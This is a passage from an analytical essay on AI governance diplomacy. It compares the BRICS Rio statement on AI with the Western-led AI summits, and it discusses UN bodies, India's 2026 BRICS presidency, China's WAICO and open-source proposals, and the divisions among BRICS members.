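The summits moved furthest towards BRICS on access for poorer countries. Jiang complains that the United States and Europe rarely raise digital capacity building when they discuss AI governance. The summit texts don't fully support this complaint, since even the Bletchley signatories wanted to help developing countries build capacity, though their declaration covers this in only one sentence. In Paris, access was the first priority listed, and nine countries founded a platform for AI in the public interest. India was the only BRICS member among them, according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The BRICS leaders still go further by calling access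 a right.

The Rio and Paris statements overlap more than any other pair. Both favour open models within national rules, cover market power, intellectual property, jobs and the environment, and leave out military AI. A note at the top of Digital Watch's copy of the Paris statement restricts the statement to civil uses, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

### Should everyone make the rules, or the countries that build AI?

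BRICS and its supporters object to who takes part in the summits as well as to the wording. AI affects every country, as the leaders in Seoul acknowledged, yet the Bletchley group contained only 28 of the UN's 193 member states. Three of those, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were African. An absent government cannot put its own problems on the agenda, and an invitation to sign later does not make up for that. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) credit the summits with progress on safety institutes but find a "glaring absence" of leadership from the Global Majority, their term for roughly the countries of the Global South. They want those countries to help originate agreements instead of joining after others have drafted them.

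Fragmentation is also a practical problem, because a small foreign ministry cannot send experts to every meeting. Citing a report by the UN's advisory body on AI, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes hundreds of guides and frameworks, but only a few states that are continuously active in the most important forums. The summits are also weaker because each host can change the subject. The thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul had disappeared from the agreed text nine months later. A permanent body with a fixed mandate might have kept the work going.

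Opening the summits to more countries has not solved this. Even the New Delhi list includes fewer than half of the UN's members and only 12 of Africa's 54 countries. By comparison, 49 of the African Union's 55 member states endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence in Kigali in April 2025, according to Okolo and Raji. When a Global South government led a summit, the resulting text was weaker. In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), Research ICT Africa welcomes the broader agenda but reports experts' doubts that the meeting could change the course of international AI governance.

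Defenders of selective forums point out that only a few companies, in a few countries, build the most capable AI systems. If the danger lies in those systems, an agreement among these companies and the governments that can regulate them would cover most of it, without waiting for nearly 200 states. A small group can also go into technical detail. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU discussed sharing information about models' capabilities, monitoring safety incidents and creating joint tests. Governments are unlikely to share such details in a forum open to their rivals.

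The record supports the claim that the summits initially moved faster than the UN. Singh credits the Bletchley summit with producing AI safety institutes (public bodies that study and test advanced models) and a system of scientific reporting. An interim scientific report on the safety of advanced AI was ready by the Seoul summit, less than seven months later. UN members agreed on the Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel in September 2024, but in July 2025 the BRICS leaders were still promising to help get the two bodies running.

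The UN has secured wider agreement on AI than any summit. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe and trustworthy AI by consensus in 2024, and the leaders at the Seoul summit welcomed it. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI applies to its 194 member states. Small countries can cite these texts when they write their own laws, but the texts do not specify which tests a dangerous model must pass.

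The Western-led summit texts do not require a company to submit a model for testing or to withhold it if it fails. They depend on a few governments staying interested. Such a small group can move quickly, but it can also stop quickly when its most important member loses interest, and by February 2025 the American government was more worried about regulation than about catastrophe.

The argument for selective membership also supports a different group from the one that met in Seoul. If membership should depend on the ability to build advanced AI, then China belongs in the group, and the G7 with three friendly countries is too narrow. BRICS also falls short by this standard because it lacks the United States. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only declarations that both China and the United States signed, and of the two, only the Bletchley text contains a warning of catastrophic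 harm and a call for developers to test their systems.

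## What have BRICS countries done since Rio?

BRICS leaders promised in the last provision of the Rio statement to take a "common, proactive position" on AI in international forums. Members show a common position when they vote the same way or have one member speak for them, but being proactive also requires the group to make its own proposals. Since July 2025, BRICS members have broadly agreed with one another at the UN, but most of the new proposals have come from China alone.

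### At the United Nations

On 26 August 2025, seven weeks after the Rio summit, the General Assembly created the UN Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel without a vote. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects in an annual report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare policies. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make rules, and both deal only with non-military AI, the same limit the BRICS leaders set for themselves in Rio.

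The leaders had promised to help get the two bodies running, so they wanted this result. But they can't take much credit for it, because Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, and neither is a BRICS member or partner country.

On 26 September, the BRICS foreign ministers met in New York and recommitted to carrying out the Rio statement (BRICS (2025)). India chaired the meeting because it was about to take over the presidency.

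The Assembly's February 2026 vote on the panel's membership is better evidence of how members behave. The Assembly approved the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had likewise told the UN that he rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

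No BRICS member sided with the United States, not even India or the United Arab Emirates, which rely on American chips. But most of America's allies in Europe and Asia also supported the panel, and 72 countries did not vote. BRICS members were part of a large majority and would probably have voted the same way without the Rio statement.

### India's presidency

BRICS leaders welcomed the more than 400 meetings held in thirty Indian cities during India's presidency in their New Delhi Declaration, reproduced in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026). Few of the presidency's results concerned AI.

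The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May 2026. TV BRICS's *BRICS Ministers of Foreign Affairs adopt joint statement* calls the outcome a 63-point joint statement, but the document is titled "Chair's Statement and Outcome Document". A chair's statement is weaker than a joint statement, and the foreign ministers' text from Rio in April 2025 took the same form. According to NDTV, one member had reservations about part of a paragraph on Yemen and the Red Sea.

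The ministers' disagreement was almost certainly about war in the Middle East, not AI. Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026) reports that four months later, the leaders could adopt their own declaration only after negotiating over differences between Iran and the Emirates on the conflict. The same dispute had probably prevented a joint statement in May. A paragraph on AI that nobody objects to can therefore still lose its standing because of a dispute over something else in the same document. A separate text like the Rio statement avoids that risk.

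On AI, the ministers pointed to opportunities for growth and sustainable development and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The leaders used very similar language on 12 September. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they recognised that AI "presents immense opportunities". *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also wanted countries to work together to widen access to AI while keeping it safe, secure, inclusive and reliable. Diplomats had apparently settled the wording by May and saw no reason to change it.

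These passages continue the Rio statement's emphasis on development and access. But the passages that news agencies reported from New Delhi contain nothing as specific as the leaders' requests in Rio for independent audits of biased systems, fair payment for rights holders and a prudent approach to AGI. In New Delhi, the leaders also reaffirmed the UN's central role in the international system, in a paragraph about global governance as a whole. That paragraph mentions "human rights", a phrase they had left out of the Rio statement, so the members evidently accept it in some settings.

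The national science academies were one of two other bodies that took up AI during India's year as chair. They devoted their joint statement, which advises governments but cannot commit them, to AI and sustainable development. They warned that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms" (BRICS Science Academies Forum, 2026). The leaders in Rio had expressed a similar fear about AGI, but the academies were describing the present.

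In July, BRICS countries signed an agreement in Bengaluru to work together on standardisation. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) calls it the group's first collective attempt to set international AI standards. Jiang Qingquan, an economist at Xiamen University of Technology, told the newspaper that members could now shape norms together inside the bodies that write standards. This is the closest BRICS has come to fulfilling its Rio promise, because standards bodies work through proposals, and others must respond to a joint one. The members have not yet published a standard under the agreement.

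### Xi's proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

At the New Delhi summit on Saturday 12 September, Xi proposed a "BRICS Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Empowering New Industrialisation", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026). The next day, at a session that included non-BRICS countries, he said China would lead an open-source AI project for BRICS. Euronews' *China's Xi Jinping proposes BRICS 'open-source AI zone'* (2026) calls the project a "zone", while other reports call it a "community".

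The project would support cooperation on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and offer seminars and training courses. It was the first of five proposals in the speech. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists the other four: a partnership between special economic zones, a cloud platform for digital skills, help building smart factories, and an alliance to train engineers and recognise their qualifications across borders. Xi was offering industrial cooperation more than governance, and Chinese firms would supply much of it.

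The leaders adopted their joint declaration on Saturday, the day before Xi presented the open-source plan. Diplomats may have discussed the plan beforehand, but the leaders could not have publicly endorsed it before he announced it. This weakens Stan's conclusion, based on the plan's absence from the declaration, that Xi had not won over the other leaders. The safest reading is that the plan remains a Chinese offer that the other members have neither accepted nor refused.

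It is also unclear how open the Chinese models would be. *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of a Japan Times report, notes that China presented open-source AI as an alternative to closed American models. Yet official Chinese commentary also indicated that China should restrict access to its models' most powerful features. Once a developer has released a model for download, other countries can keep using it whatever China decides later. But they would have no right to its successor, and old models soon lose much of their value because the field moves so fast.

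Xi also invited BRICS members to join the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had created outside BRICS. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it on 26 July 2025, less than three weeks after the BRICS leaders agreed in Rio that fragmentation must be avoided "at all costs". Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai and set up to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance.

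At least five of the ten undisputed BRICS members have signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia were founders, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Iran signed on 31 July, as did Vietnam, a BRICS partner country (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). These accounts do not name India among the signatories. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, but that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

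WAICO may contradict the Rio statement, because it is independent of the UN and its mandate for global AI governance overlaps with that of the UN Global Dialogue. If Western governments had founded such a body, BRICS members would probably have cited it as an example of the fragmentation they oppose. WAICO's supporters can point out that its founding agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, and that the BRICS leaders had accepted "complementary roles" for other bodies.

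WAICO also makes China less dependent on BRICS. A country can join WAICO by signing, so China can build a membership without first persuading India or anyone else. China can still use BRICS to recruit members and announce projects, and it will chair the group in 2027. Chinese state media suggest that AI, the digital economy and green development will be priorities that year. As chair, China can put the open-source project and WAICO on the agenda, but it will need every member's consent to include them in a joint declaration.

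### What divides the members

Jiang lists eight challenges for BRICS cooperation on AI, most of them differences among the members, including in their capacity, laws, ideas of sovereignty, dependence on Western technology, and views of the UN's role. The disagreement about the UN is awkward for BRICS because its leaders made the UN the core of their position in Rio.

The gap in capacity shows in when governments began to plan. China and the Emirates published national AI strategies in 2017, Ethiopia and Iran did so only in 2024, and South Africa was still drafting a policy in 2026. In an interview with China Daily, Jiang presented the members' differences as complementary strengths. China has a complete AI industry and open models, Russia and India have talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have many places to apply the technology. The arrangement Jiang describes may be good for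 growth, but in it China supplies AI and several other members mainly use it. The leaders had warned in Rio against new forms of technological dependence.

Differences in data laws would complicate any joint project. Russia requires companies to store personal data in the country first, while India's 2023 data protection law lets them send it abroad unless the government has restricted the destination. Brazil allows transfers to countries with adequate protection, or under contracts and other safeguards. A hospital network training a diagnostic model on patient data from all three countries would have to satisfy the strictest rule, or leave the data where it was and move the model between countries.

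Most members also fall into three groups by their relationship to Western technology. India and the Gulf states buy it in large quantities. Brazil, South Africa and Egypt use it but look for alternatives. Sanctions and export controls cut Russia and Iran off from much of it. China doesn't fit any of these groups well, since it faces American controls on advanced chips but can make much of the technology it needs and exports it too.

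The Emirates' dealings with Microsoft show how far apart these positions are. In April 2024, less than four months after the Emirates joined BRICS, Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. The American and Emirati governments supported the deal with security assurances, and G42 had already begun to remove Chinese equipment and sell its Chinese investments under American pressure. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that its spending in the Emirates would reach $15.2 billion by the end of the decade. It had obtained American licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips there.

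An Emirati official could reasonably call this digital sovereignty because the government chose its supplier and the data centres that run the models are in the UAE. A Russian official would call it the opposite because the United States decides whether to allow further chip exports to the UAE. Both could endorse the Rio statement's support for "technological autonomy" without agreeing on what it requires.

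The deal also limits what BRICS members can do together. If they pooled their computing power, researchers in Ethiopia or Iran could train models in Abu Dhabi. But the United States restricts Iran's access to the chips this would require, so the Emirates would risk losing its licences if it let Iranian researchers use them. It would have to exclude Iran from the pool or stay out of it. A member in this position can sign a general declaration without the risk it would take by sharing a data centre.

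A Chinese university published Jiang's account for a forum at China's World AI Conference. One of the eight challenges it lists is "suppression" by some Western countries, while none of the headings concerns dependence on China. *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026), from India's Hindustan Times, treats Xi's offer as a reminder of why India prefers a "third way" between Washington and Beijing, an approach India had promoted at the AI Impact Summit. India therefore has reason to resist a BRICS AI policy led by China even where it agrees with the content. Chinese analysts who spoke to Deng (2026) for *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* saw common interests in applications, open-source technology and digital infrastructure, but thought the two countries needed more political trust to act on them.

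Brazil, by contrast, was a founding member of WAICO, even though its president had led the effort in Rio to put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil may see no conflict between these positions, or it may value a seat in a new organisation more than avoiding overlap between institutions.

### Is an "overlapping consensus" enough?

Divisions like these need not prevent cooperation. Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026), in *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, argue that BRICS is building an alternative to both the European Union's strict regulation and the American reliance on companies. On their account, members need an "overlapping consensus" rather than identical laws, with all accepting the same general principles because each can interpret them to suit its own interests. Digital sovereignty works well as such a principle because Russia can take it to mean replacing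 imports, China can use it to justify state control and support for national champions, and India can fit it to its "AI for All" programme.

The argument's strength is that it explains how governments with such different systems agreed on a 2,000-word text, without holding BRICS to a goal the group never had. Agonnoude and colleagues stress that the members want to align their principles for joint action in international forums, not to create a regulator above the state. They also accept that enlargement has made common standards harder to reach.

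Their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. They traced how often and in what context summit declarations from 2020 to 2025 used the words "sovereignty", "inclusiveness" and "fairness", and found that the use of "sovereignty" had moved from general politics into technology. The declarations show what members will sign, but not whether they act on it. Their comparison of national laws and strategies covers only the five countries that made up BRICS until 2024, so it leaves out the United Arab Emirates and Iran, where the principle is hardest to apply.

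There is also a problem with the concept of an overlapping consensus, which comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He asked how citizens with different religions and moral views could share a just society. In an overlapping consensus, people support the same principles for moral reasons of their own, and continue to support them when the balance of power changes. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves its interests. An agreement that each government interprets to suit its interests is closer to a modus vivendi.

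The difference matters because a truce breaks down when interests change, as it did in February 2026, when nearly all the members endorsed the AI Impact declaration even though it does not mention the UN. The UN vote the same month is weak evidence to the contrary, because BRICS members gave up nothing by supporting the panel and most of the world also supported it.

On this record, BRICS members agree enough to issue joint declarations and to vote the same way on popular proposals. They have not yet taken a joint position that required any of them to give something up. Agonnoude and colleagues recommend three projects that would go further: a digital platform for aligning standards, faster mutual recognition of certificates, and a joint language model for the languages and cultures of the Global South. The Bengaluru agreement may be a start on the first. Xi's open-source community resembles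 the third, except that China would lead it.

Mutual recognition would be the hardest of the three. If Brazil accepted a Russian certificate that an AI system was safe, Brazilian patients or borrowers would depend on tests that their own regulator had not carried out. Brazil would need to know what the Russian testers had measured and trust them to report failures. Mutual recognition would also be the most informative of the three, because governments would first have to agree on what a system must do to pass, whereas they can sign a declaration on sovereignty while meaning different things by it.
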